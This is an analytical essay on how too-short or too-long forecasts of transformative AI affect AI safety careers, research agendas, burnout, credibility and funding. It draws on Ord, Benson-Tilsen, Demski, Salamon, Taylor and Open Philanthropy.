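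Transformer's article describes several causes for AI safety research moving away from universities, and only some of the evidence concerns timelines. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI to take off in two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." The article also reports that the time it takes to write papers puts off safety researchers whose timelines are shrinking. Short timelines are therefore a plausible cause, but Hilton is describing how someone might think, and the article doesn't give the number of researchers who have left academia for this reason.

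Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, hundreds of millions of dollars and a dedicated team of engineers. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, says "Computer science in academia is not structured to support that." David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models, and that work without access to those models can feel less relevant. The feeling is only partly accurate, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

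Publishing is also slow compared with AI development. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months. Gleave says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. These delays affect all machine learning researchers, including those with no opinion about when transformative AI will arrive. Overworked computer science academics also increasingly use ChatGPT to review papers, a practice that ICML, a major conference, has condemned.

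Some of the distance between safety researchers and academia predates these pressures. Krueger says most academics regarded work on AI alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. In 2023 he listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in machine-learning venues: they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons was explicitly about when AI would arrive, though short timelines may be part of why they were busy.

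If everyone learned that transformative AI was due in 2050, people would have more reason to start doctorates and wait for reviewers. But universities would still have too few chips, and conferences would still lag behind the latest models. So better forecasts would reverse only part of the move away from academia, and Transformer's interviews don't show how large that part is. People also skip doctorates for personal reasons. Irpan skipped one for a residency at Google, and says it was the right choice given what he knew about himself at the time.

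There is also no shortage of people who want training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally at Harvard, told Transformer that "Academia is not hurting for students." Applications to MATS, a programme that matches early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Supervisors seem to be in short supply. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had drawn some academics who study language processing into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. If supervisors are the bottleneck, a three-year test rules out training doctoral students and giving some of them faculty posts, which is one of the main ways to produce more supervisors.

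### Foundational research

Some research is slow because each idea depends on the last, which Ord called serial depth. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing existential risk from AI, thinks the study of intelligence is like this and that adding people can barely speed it up. He is talking about building AGI, by which he means AI that works out how to work things out, and so reshapes the world as humanity has. If this also holds for making AGI safe, a community that starts late can't catch up by hiring more people.

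In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) argues that alignment is too hard for anyone to solve within five years. He thinks most people working on it should be open to lines of thought that will probably help only in twenty years. One slow project he favours is enhancing human intelligence. If people can't solve alignment in time but enhanced humans could, producing those humans a year earlier is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year. Work on enhancement achieves nothing if AGI arrives in 2029.

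He explains how slow work can go unfunded even if nobody's forecast is wrong. Each funder ranks the available projects and pays for only the top few. If funders all agree that AI is probably coming soon, their lists will be similar, with quick projects at the top. Projects that would help in thirty years, but not in ten, then get nothing, even though they should get some funding.

In an invented example, ten funders can make one grant each. The first grant for quick work is worth 10 units, and each further one is worth a unit less. The first grant for slow work is worth 6 units, after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, and each further one is also worth a unit less. If every funder chooses the kind of work whose first grant is worth more, quick work gets all ten grants, with a total value of 55. Seven quick grants and three slow ones would be worth 64. The funders can reach that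 total without changing their forecasts if they decide in turn and each takes account of the grants already made.

The neglect then becomes harder to undo, because researchers who don't expect funding for slow projects stop proposing them. Funders see few good slow proposals, and this doesn't bother them much because they expect AI soon. Checking what other funders support no longer helps at this stage, because there are no slow proposals left to fund. So a lack of good applications is poor evidence that slow research isn't worth doing.

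Benson-Tilsen describes a believable mechanism, but he doesn't measure how large its effect has been. Ord suspects something similar, though less firmly. In the Forethought essay, he says he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that need five years or more. But he isn't sure they are betting on early arrival, because it is hard to know everything they are doing.

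### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on the next ten years

In July 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated timelines in writing with Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who largely agreed with *AI 2027*. The debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, opens with Benson-Tilsen's claim that people trying to reduce existential risk strongly overemphasise plans that help if AGI comes within ten years. He wanted to support this claim by showing that AGI is not extremely likely to come that soon, so most of the debate is about when AGI will arrive.

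Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Benson-Tilsen himself put AGI by 2030 at around 1% or less. He thinks it probably needs several new ideas of a kind most researchers never have, and that language models improved so quickly because they were absorbing a stock of human writing that is running out.

Demski replied that AI companies had already changed their methods twice in the past few years, first by training models to chat and then by training them to reason. He expected further changes to come faster as AI took over more of the programming. After going through the next few years step by step, he concluded that an intelligence explosion would happen before 2030 only if one or two more big changes in training were enough, or if larger models alone could produce one before the money ran out in about 2028. He lowered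 his estimate from 50% to about 30%.

This was a large concession on the forecast, but Demski didn't say whether plans for the next ten years get too much effort. His new number doesn't settle it either. In the previous section's worked example, the best share of today's effort for early arrival was p(1+R), where R is the later effort that will come anyway. If "early" means by 2030, the two men's estimates give these shares:

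| Chance of early arrival | Best share if no later effort is coming (R = 0) | Best share if three times today's effort is coming (R = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Demski, at first) | 50% | 100% |
| 30% (Demski, at the end) | 30% | 100% |
| 1% (Benson-Tilsen) | 1% | 4% |

Demski's change of mind moves a fifth of the effort if no later help is coming, and none if a lot is coming. Benson-Tilsen would give early arrival very little effort in either case. In the comments he says that even a 10% chance of AI arriving by 2030 would probably lead people to act wrongly. His case therefore depends heavily on his own forecast, which few people in the field share. His earlier point about funders who all pick from the same list better supports the claim about effort, because it holds even if he is wrong about the date.

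The estimates in the debate are also more than a year old, and Lifland and colleagues have since forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. Benson-Tilsen told a commenter that AI solutions to unsolved mathematical problems had changed his mind very little. He was watching for AI that invents concepts mathematicians find interesting, which he considers a narrower test than proving something new.

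Slow research is hard to plan around a forecast that shifts as much as Demski's. He says his median is decades away when he has been talking with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away when he has been talking with Kokotajlo. Someone who chose projects by such a forecast could start a ten-year research programme after one conversation and abandon it after the next.

Demski's closing remarks matter more for lead times. He describes a professor whose vision for an AI system would take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build, and asks what happens if AI cuts those thirty years to a few weeks. He is talking about research into AI itself, but if AI could speed up foundational safety research as much, a funder who had neglected that research could still get it done late, and expecting AI too soon would do much less harm.

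This may not recover everything that was lost. Demski himself says that AI safety is hard to make progress on because ideas are difficult to evaluate, whereas people trying to make AI more capable can test theirs. Quicker programming helps least when researchers can't tell whether an idea has worked. An AI that does thirty years of research in weeks would already be close to transformative, or past it, so people might have little time to use the results. It also wouldn't give a government department the experienced staff it failed to hire ten years earlier.

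### Whether short programmes and direct work fill the gap

The main reply to worries about the pipeline of future researchers is that people can also train outside doctorates, through short programmes such as MATS or through direct work. Someone who spends three years testing AI models gains skills and contacts and may be able to supervise others. On this view, the loss from a timeline forecast that was too short is only the difference between what people would have learned on the slow route and what they learned on the quick one.

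The growth of the field supports this. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. New doctorates in AI safety can't explain much of that growth, because a student who began one in 2022 wouldn't normally have finished by 2025. Irpan's career is a small example from another part of AI. Google kept him on after a one-year residency, and by the time he might have been finishing a doctorate, he was an established researcher with no regrets.

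But some of the people who joined AI safety between 2022 and 2025 probably already had doctorates. If so, the field was partly relying on training from a time when fewer people expected transformative AI within a few years. It could rely on those earlier doctorates for some time before a fall in new ones became visible.

The quick routes also seem to leave gaps in people's training. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing have complained that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with the academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Rushed direct work may also teach people less if it wears them out or ties them to a narrow agenda. Foundational research requires staying with one question for years, and a researcher who has only run experiments lasting a few weeks has had little practice at that.

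Even short training programmes are partly long-term investments. Ord lists training promising students as slow work because most of the benefit comes later in their careers. A funder who applied a strict three-year test would cut much of this training too, so the reply works only if funders look somewhat further ahead than three years.

The programmes also need mentors. Applications to MATS grew about 20-fold over roughly the period in which the AI safety workforce grew 2.75-fold, so there are now about seven times as many applicants per potential mentor as before. Many applicants may be unsuitable, and some people apply more than once. Still, a programme can add places within a year only if experienced people are available to supervise the new participants. Faculty posts and long fellowships would produce more such people, but a funder who expects transformative AI in 2029 has little reason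 to pay for either.

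## What is lost when AI arrives later than planned for: people, quality and credibility

People who expect transformative AI in 2029 may work hours they couldn't keep up for a decade, choose projects they can finish quickly, and tell the public that time is short. If AI arrives in 2040 instead, they will have eleven more years of research and persuasion to do after 2029, but some may be burned out and fewer people may listen to their next warning.

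### Burnout

People on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, often call AI risk an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon (2022) reports that various people told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of it. Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, compares this to borrowing from the future. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals, exercise and time off, or by running up credit card debt. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone with five hours left, but someone with a year left will probably get more done by sleeping normally.

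The loss from misjudging AI's arrival date depends on how long the damage lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher works at 1.3 times a sustainable pace for three years, burns out, and then manages only 0.6 times the sustainable pace. The researcher stays ahead of a steady colleague for about five and a quarter years, but after ten years has done 8.1 years' worth of work to the colleague's ten. Ord's forecast gives about an 80% chance that AI will take more than five years, so overworking usually means less work done by the time it arrives. On Kokotajlo's shorter forecast, overworking comes out ahead about half the time or a little more.

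Retirement savings work in a similar way. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, includes the claim that there is no point in saving for retirement among things its author hears in the AI risk community. Suppose someone who would otherwise save the same amount every year from 25 to 64, earning 5% above inflation, skips the first five years because they expect AI to arrive. If it doesn't, they will have about a quarter less at 65. How serious that loss is depends on the person. In another forum discussion, one participant said that not saving in their early twenties had seemed a comfortable risk, and another agreed that such choices aren't very risky for young people with skills employers want.

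The evidence that short timelines cause burnout is weak. Salamon says she sees burnout more often than she thinks is good for reducing AI risk. She has watched people exhaust themselves in machine learning internships because they thought AI meant they should work hard. A number of people have also told her that they lost serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of AI safety or effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good). But she gives no counts and doesn't compare these people with those in other demanding jobs. She also sees people outside AI safety treating all sorts of things as emergencies, so the habit may have little to do with forecasts.

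One reader offered a different explanation for burnout. The people he had in mind had poor working conditions, with heavy pressure and little power, management or resources, or had relied on empty promises of support and community. These causes would do the same damage if everyone expected AI in 2060. Salamon liked the observation, but replied that she had sometimes heard people use the emergency to justify leaving bad working conditions in place, because improving them would take up managers' time. So a short timeline could still contribute to burnout through the manager's forecast rather than the employee's. She also suspected that some people deliberately let newcomers expect more support than they will get, but acknowledged that this would be harder to check.

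Individual accounts are mixed. One commenter on the 2025 post said he would work about as hard if his timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by fifteen, and blamed his periods of burnout mostly on his surroundings and on mistakes in his thinking. But Kokotajlo said it had been psychologically nice to have his timelines lengthening again, which they hadn't done between 2020 and 2024. These accounts don't isolate the effect of timelines, and neither would a survey that only counted burnt-out researchers. To separate the effect of a short timeline from that of, say, a bad manager, a survey would have to follow the same people for several years and record their forecasts, hours, working conditions and health.

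Even a perfect forecast might not prevent much of the damage. Salamon thought in 2022 that the most dangerous period could be a couple of years away or more than thirty, but she based her advice mainly on how little anyone knew about making AI safe. Unlike someone working extra hours to make a mortgage payment, someone working them to make AI safe may be following a plan that won't help. She suspected that many people who were burning themselves out would contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building general abilities such as engineering skill, scientific knowledge and experience of finishing projects in groups. If she is right, neglecting those abilities was a mistake even if AI arrives when forecast.

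*Consider chilling out in 2028* focuses more on how long people have to stay alarmed. Its author argues that the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. Alarm makes sense in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, people can't stay alarmed that long and end up exhausted as well as trapped. The author also expects people to burn out when they believe a problem is dire and can't see their work affecting it.

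A commenter who had decided to take things easier, partly because of burnout, agreed that exhaustion was a real problem but thought people should relax now and sprint when the end is near, with a few always sprinting as a hedge. This saves the most energy if people can recognise the last two years as they begin. Kokotajlo's median moved by years in both directions between early 2025 and late 2026, so anyone using it as the signal would have had trouble deciding when to start sprinting.

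### Rushed agendas

A short timeline can also make finished research less useful, because it gives researchers reason to choose questions they can answer quickly using current models. In an invented example, a quick study of a current model produces 1 unit of useful knowledge but loses 30% of its value each year. A more general study takes the same effort and produces half a unit, but loses only 5% a year. After two years the quick study is worth slightly more (0.49 units to 0.45), but after nine years it is worth far less (0.04 to 0.32). A researcher who expects AI in two years is right to choose the quick study on that forecast, but gives up most of the possible value if AI takes nine years.

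Policy can go wrong in the same way. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. The controls therefore help most if transformative AI arrives before China can make its own advanced chips. In his Forethought essay, Ord says the White House considered this when drafting the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. By 2035, he writes, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips, and the controls may well have backfired. That would be an example of a short horizon making a policy worse, though the outcome is still unknown, and officials may have had other reasons for accepting the risk.

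Ord also warns against compromising one's values to appeal to the people who now run AI companies and governments. If transformative AI comes in 2035, a safety group that compromised its values may have to deal with those people's successors instead.

Short timelines may have shaped the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI reported that its senior staff had come to think shorter timelines were more likely, and that this changed which research was likely to produce useful results before AGI arrived. It began new lines of research that year. At the end of 2020 it judged that they had largely failed, meaning that its research leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus.

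But timelines probably didn't cause the failure. In its 2017 update, MIRI also gave a medium-to-high probability to no AGI by 2035, and said it was already moving towards its new priorities for other reasons. Much of the new research was a search for different foundations for AI, which isn't how people try to get quick results from current models. Ambitious research often fails within three years, whatever the researchers believe about deadlines. And since 2035 is still years away, nobody can yet say that MIRI's revised timeline was too short.

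Haste may also damage people's judgement. *Consider chilling out in 2028* blames the strategy of frightening people for some of the bad behaviour its author has seen in the community, including deceit about what projects were for and believing that the ends justify the means. The author admits to behaving badly too. The post also says that many efforts to reduce AI risk seem to have had no effect on when AI will arrive, or to have brought it closer, and that CFAR's main contribution was arguably helping to inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. These are one insider's impressions, and they don't show what would have happened if everyone had been calmer, since Musk might have founded an AI company anyway.

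### Credibility after a missed date

When people warn that AI will transform the world by a particular year and it doesn't, others may ignore their next warning. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because *AI 2027* is widely known and the press often treated it as a precise prediction. He worries that the public will dismiss the wider community as well as the people who named the year. If transformative AI then arrived in 2035, those trying to prevent a catastrophe might already have lost much of the influence they needed.

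Suppose a listener at first thinks a forecaster is as likely to be right as a sceptic who gives AI a 5% chance of arriving by a certain date. If the date passes without AI, Bayes' rule gives the following results for how much trust the forecaster should lose.

| Forecaster's chance of arrival by the date | Listener's trust before | Listener's trust after |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Kokotajlo's chance for 2028, as Ord reports it) | 50% | 43% |
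| 50% (the middle of Lifland and colleagues' later range for arrival before 2028) | 50% | 34% |
| 95% (a near-certain forecast) | 50% | 5% |

A missed date should badly damage the credibility of a forecaster who was nearly certain, but it does little harm to one who was openly unsure. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, people will have good reason to trust his next date much less.

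In practice, people who hear a year rarely hear the probability that goes with it. Ord says most of them treat a named year as the moment they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. A listener who took the title *AI 2027* as a near-certain forecast would apply the last row of the table to authors who had never been confident in 2027. (The authors' latest forecasts do put a lot of probability on 2027, so they now have more to lose if that year is uneventful.)

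Yudkowsky complained that the title "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain and harmed more cooperative people. Kokotajlo replied that his group would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. In the group's survey to choose a name, Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and his second "Crunchtime 2027". With hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the published title. Another participant defended the published title, arguing that the alternatives would have attracted less attention.

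In a further reply, one person questioned how much the year matters. If AI has clearly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, they argued, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped. This seems right about the broader public, who will probably judge the warning by how much AI has visibly changed. But a funder or minister who planned around the year has more reason to care that it was wrong.

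The discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that the message people receive can be more extreme than the forecasts behind it. The post proposes that the community stop and reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like 2025. A commenter objected that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that the proposed review made no sense under about 80% of registered predictions. The post's author, who had joined the community in 2011, hadn't known this and said almost everything they heard was about AGI in the next few years. If someone had this impression after fourteen years in the community, outsiders could easily have it too.

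The same commenter agreed that very short timelines got more than their share of coverage. He thought there was a reasonable case for this, since the scenarios in which AI arrives soon are the ones that require action now. But he expected many people to conclude that safety researchers had confidently predicted an early date, and expected this to cause conflict in most possible futures. He offered to help write scenarios like *AI 2027* for longer timelines.

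Missed dates can also be hard to learn from. The post's author points out that if the events of *AI 2027* don't happen, people could argue that the scenario's popularity prevented them, and carry on as before. The author therefore wanted the community to work out in advance what it would expect to see if the scenario had simply been wrong. A commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better time for a review, because growth in computing power should slow around 2030 if transformative AI hasn't arrived.

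Forecasters could avoid most of the damage by giving their whole probability distribution and saying that the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. On another forum, one defender of AI safety spending argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify it. He wanted people to emphasise their uncertainty again, as they did before ChatGPT, but thought it possible that such modest warnings would achieve too little if AI really was coming soon. When people who sincerely expect AI soon keep quiet to protect their reputations, others are more likely to overestimate how long it will take.

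### The 2022 appeal to sound an alarm

In April 2022, a run of new AI systems, including Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, prompted *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The appeal gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years (2025 to 2029). It asked the leaders of effective altruism (EA) to act within weeks or months and switch together to advocacy among AI experts, with restrictions on computing power as a goal.

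The appeal's author withdrew it on 10 April, apologising that it had been rash and lacked clearly defined goals. The author still stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI, but no longer thought an alarm would lead to the careful, coordinated effort needed. The author was also unsure that AI built this way could improve itself very quickly, which had been the main reason for an alarm.

Readers' comments had prompted the change. One reader, who spent time around the movement's leaders, pointed out that the post contained no plan. He feared that an alarm would use up the movement's influence on something with no real chance of working, and perhaps leave people unable to think carefully. Another expected governments to respond with hasty, badly aimed bans to appear to be doing everything they could.

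So the retraction is evidence that urgency can produce a poor plan, but only weak evidence about the danger of naming dates. The appeal had dismissed that danger, arguing that AI would change society so visibly that nobody would lose credibility if AI hadn't rapidly improved itself within three years. ChatGPT came out later that year, and a reader who looked back after about three years thought the appeal had been right and its critics wrong. Another replied that the forecast had been a correct update but the appeal still hadn't named a concrete action. Another reader checked a bet on short timelines and found that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions but neither of the two "real world" ones.

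Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, had quoted the appeal's passage with the three-to-seven-year range that same month, in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022). Someone who retracts a warning can add a note to the original, as the appeal's author did, but can't be sure of reaching everyone who read it elsewhere. A cautious forecast therefore has to be cautious in the sentences people are likely to quote.

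### Whether near dates attract money

In 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the more serious charge that social and financial pressures were making AI timelines too short. She argued that a project is easier to fund if people expect it to succeed soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. It received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and Taylor says it was widely considered a failure.

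Fear of competitors can also attract funding. In 1982 Japan began Fifth Generation, a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the US Defense Department responded with their own programmes. The project fell far short of its goals. According to a 1992 New York Times article that Taylor quotes, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government support. Taylor thought this resembled the argument, made by people in AI risk, that their own side must build AGI first because others would build it unsafely.

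She also objected to secrecy. One organisation claimed that AGI was probably coming within 20 years, but said it couldn't share many of its reasons because they would help others build it sooner. Outsiders had no way to check such a claim. She thought people were mostly deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying, and she didn't claim to be certain that AGI would take longer than 20 years.

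One critic replied that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, so the incentives of technology companies had little bearing on whether they were right. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Another reader answered that non-profits and universities also gain when a technology seems both powerful and dangerous, because this creates demand for their advice.

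Other critics said AI researchers faced the opposite pressure. Many researchers remembered periods when exaggerated hopes had led to a collapse in funding, and they considered long timelines more respectable. If near dates do bring in money, this history suggests that when those dates pass, donors may withdraw support from careful researchers as well as from those who made the promises.

Taylor's critics also pointed out that people can rationally put more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, as Cotton-Barratt's model shows. So an outsider who sees most of the money going to work on early AI can't conclude that the funders have exaggerated its probability. One commenter suggested that people should estimate the probabilities before deciding how to weight them, to avoid misleading themselves.

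Taylor's historical examples show that people have sometimes gained from exaggerated claims about AI, but not how often. The examples also come mostly from people trying to build AI, not from those trying to make it safe. Later events have also counted against the sceptics. About six years after defending the idea that researchers were cautious, one person said she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that its promoters had been right in 2019 that most people underrated it. This doesn't settle whether predicting that AI will arrive soon brings in money. A funder could test that more directly by checking whether grant applications that assume nearer arrival dates do better than others of similar quality.

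## What is lost when AI arrives sooner than planned for

A researcher who expects transformative AI in 2045 can sensibly spend the next ten years on a doctorate, a teaching post and a first group of students, and leave the hardest safety problems until they are easier to see. If AI arrives in 2033, those students will still be writing their theses and nobody in the group will have done that research. Someone else with the same forecast might do nothing because 2045 is so far away. Both have made a too-long error, but the first has at least begun training students.

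### Deferral and complacency

The researcher with students is deferring, which means putting effort into capacity now so that more people can do the work later. The person who does nothing is complacent. Deferral risks leaving too little time for the work. In an invented example, a community of 100 people can start research immediately, or everyone can recruit for ten years, growing the community by 20% a year, and then switch to research. The table shows how many researcher-years they complete before AI arrives under each plan.

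| AI arrives after | Research from the start | Ten years of recruiting first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 800 | 0 |
| 12 years | 1,200 | 1,238 |
| 15 years | 1,500 | 3,096 |
| 25 years | 2,500 | 9,288 |

Deferral produces nothing before year ten. The two plans are about level if AI takes 12 years, and deferral does far better if it takes 25. If recruits need three years of training before they can do research, the plans are level at about 13 years instead, because many of the newest members are still training when the switch comes.

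People who knew the arrival date would switch from recruiting to research about five and a half years before it. At that point, another year of recruiting would increase the workforce by about the same proportion as it would reduce the time left for research. People who defer research therefore usually err by switching too late, and the size of the error depends on how long after that point they switch.

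People who are complacent about advanced AI have no preparatory work to redirect if it arrives early. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines argued that there was no evidence of very advanced AI coming in the next 30 years or so. They concluded that everyone should ignore it and work on existing problems such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions, and some dismissed concerns about advanced AI as science fiction. The existing problems were real, but if everyone had worked only on those, nobody would have been preparing for the possibility that the forecast was wrong.

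Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of the two a person is doing. One useful sign is whether the person's plan includes a date or event for starting direct work. Without one, someone can keep building capacity for as long as AI looks distant.

Money also takes time to have an effect. Coefficient Giving says in its 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, that organisations need time to hire, expand and plan, so resources they receive today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years. If a funder waits for clear signs of AI's arrival, the organisations it funds will still need that time to grow afterwards.

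The deadline for useful research may also come before transformative AI does. In his Forethought essay, Ord expects the uncertainty about timing to last until events are so close that only the most "knee-jerk responses" are possible. Politicians may lose interest well before then. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. The US Senate's forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation that year, California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and an organised lobby against regulation emerged. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, hadn't predicted so much opposition and wonders whether safety advocates provoked some of it by overstepping. Interest can return, but a policy researcher who was still in training in 2023 missed a year in which lawmakers were unusually willing to listen.

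### How far past forecasts moved

According to Ord, the average Metaculus forecast for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. A ten-year recruiting effort would finish well before AGI under the earlier forecast, but not under the later one.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also shifted, so someone who plans for long timelines today is planning for roughly what used to count as short. Toner recalls that "short timelines" used to mean a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that the chance of such AI by 2036 was above 10%. Now, Ord notes, many people known for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. One of them, Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

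A reader of Toner's essay objected that this describes people in technology circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. The reader thought the physicists might know too little about recent AI, and that people in technology might know too little about physics.

Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to check, and some were far too low. One example comes from the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post by Yudkowsky. In 2022 a panel of superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate predictions) forecast that the most expensive training runs would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. By 2025, companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single frontier model, so spending reached the panel's 2050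 figure about 25 years early. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025.

The same discussion shows how easily people exaggerate such failures afterwards. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Another participant looked up the report and found that they had given at least 5%. Giving 5% to something that then happens isn't a great embarrassment on its own. The forecast of training costs is harder to excuse, and both forecasts erred in the same direction.

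In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that new models were still reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or domain experts had predicted, though the experts had done better than the superforecasters. He adds that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, and each year it hadn't. He acknowledges that extrapolating from repeated surprises like these is also how investors inflate bubbles.

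None of this proves that forecasts put transformative AI itself too late. One person who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that it hasn't arrived yet. Another, Matthew Barnett, defended Cotra's median of about 2050. She was forecasting when AI would be able to make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times its present rate, and Barnett's own median for that was around 2045. Researchers who planned for 2050 may still prove right about the date, even though they underestimated how good AI would be in 2025.

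### Ord's 2014 advice in hindsight

Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project is a good test case for deferral because it gave a schedule of a decade spent mainly on building capacity, followed by more research on specific risks.

The decade ended in 2024. Ord's median forecast is now 2038, only two years earlier than 2040, the earlier of the two survey medians he used. The second stage would therefore last 14 years instead of 16. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that automated researchers will arrive in 2027, it would last about three years.

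Even then, ten years of recruiting followed by three of research gives 1,858 researcher-years in the invented example above. The best schedule for an arrival after 13 years would have switched to research in the eighth year and produced about 2,160, so switching late loses only 14%. Had AI arrived in 2025, the loss would have been 59%. These figures assume steady growth and treat every researcher-year as equal, so they ignore research that has to happen in sequence. But they suggest that Ord's schedule made sense even if AI would arrive before 2040. With growth of 20% a year, recruiting for ten years from 2014 is the best plan if AI arrives in about mid-2029.

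Ord's reason for putting off specific research also looks good. In 2014 he listed several ways early work could be wasted, including that later tools might make the same work easier. Language models have since made a lot of safety research easier. Berger expected the returns to technical work to keep growing as AI became capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions of risk. He also reports being disappointed by the results of Open Philanthropy's earlier technical grants. This fits Ord's view that research would be worth more later, but it can't confirm his guess that the difference might be more than tenfold. Confirming that would require knowing what the same money would have achieved at both times.

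Efforts to grow the field also succeeded in at least some cases. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by a few students at Stanford. The project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. According to Coefficient Giving, over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If the funder had waited until 2024 to make that grant, there would be far fewer trained researchers to hire today.

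Ord thought people might still need to do some research early on to find out whether a risk was credible, to win academic respect, and to stop the movement from becoming too abstract to hold together. These exceptions make his advice safer than the all-or-nothing version in the example, but harder to test, since a supporter could count most useful early research as an exception.

In 2026 a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again, 12 years after Ord wrote it. The curator asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly over that decade, or should have focused more on funding, power, general expertise, and the size and cohesion of the community. A poll covered part of this question. One person called the decade a marked success but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that people had several times taken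 resources away from projects that were growing well. Another wished the movement had invested in community growth as the School for Moral Ambition does, and credited the school with getting Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third said they answered largely based on their view that people with short AI timelines dominated the discussion too much.

So these three were, if anything, complaining that the movement had done too little of what Ord recommended, not that research had started too late. But their answers are weak evidence about whether AI safety research was late, because the question covered all of effective altruism and most forum users are people the movement succeeded in reaching.

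A different forecast might not have changed funding much in the early years. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, it mainly paid for talent pipelines and new research centres. Coefficient Giving, as it is now called, says a lack of talent and strategic clarity held it back at first. A funder who expected AI in 2030 would have faced the same shortages, and would also have had to train people before there was much research to pay for. The forecast would have mattered more towards the end of the decade, when there were more researchers and a funder could choose how quickly to expand their work.

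### Open Philanthropy's timelines and spending

Yudkowsky argues that Open Philanthropy did real damage by expecting AI too late. He says its position in 2020 centred on Cotra's report, whose median forecast put AI 30 years away, and on an estimated risk of catastrophe of about 5%. He believes these views controlled its grants and that it promoted them at the expense of better ones. He compares the organisation to an expert on a sinking ship who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of it sinking as early as next week. He invited people to show him that anyone with shorter timelines had power over substantial funding before ChatGPT, and merely letting staff disagree would not count.

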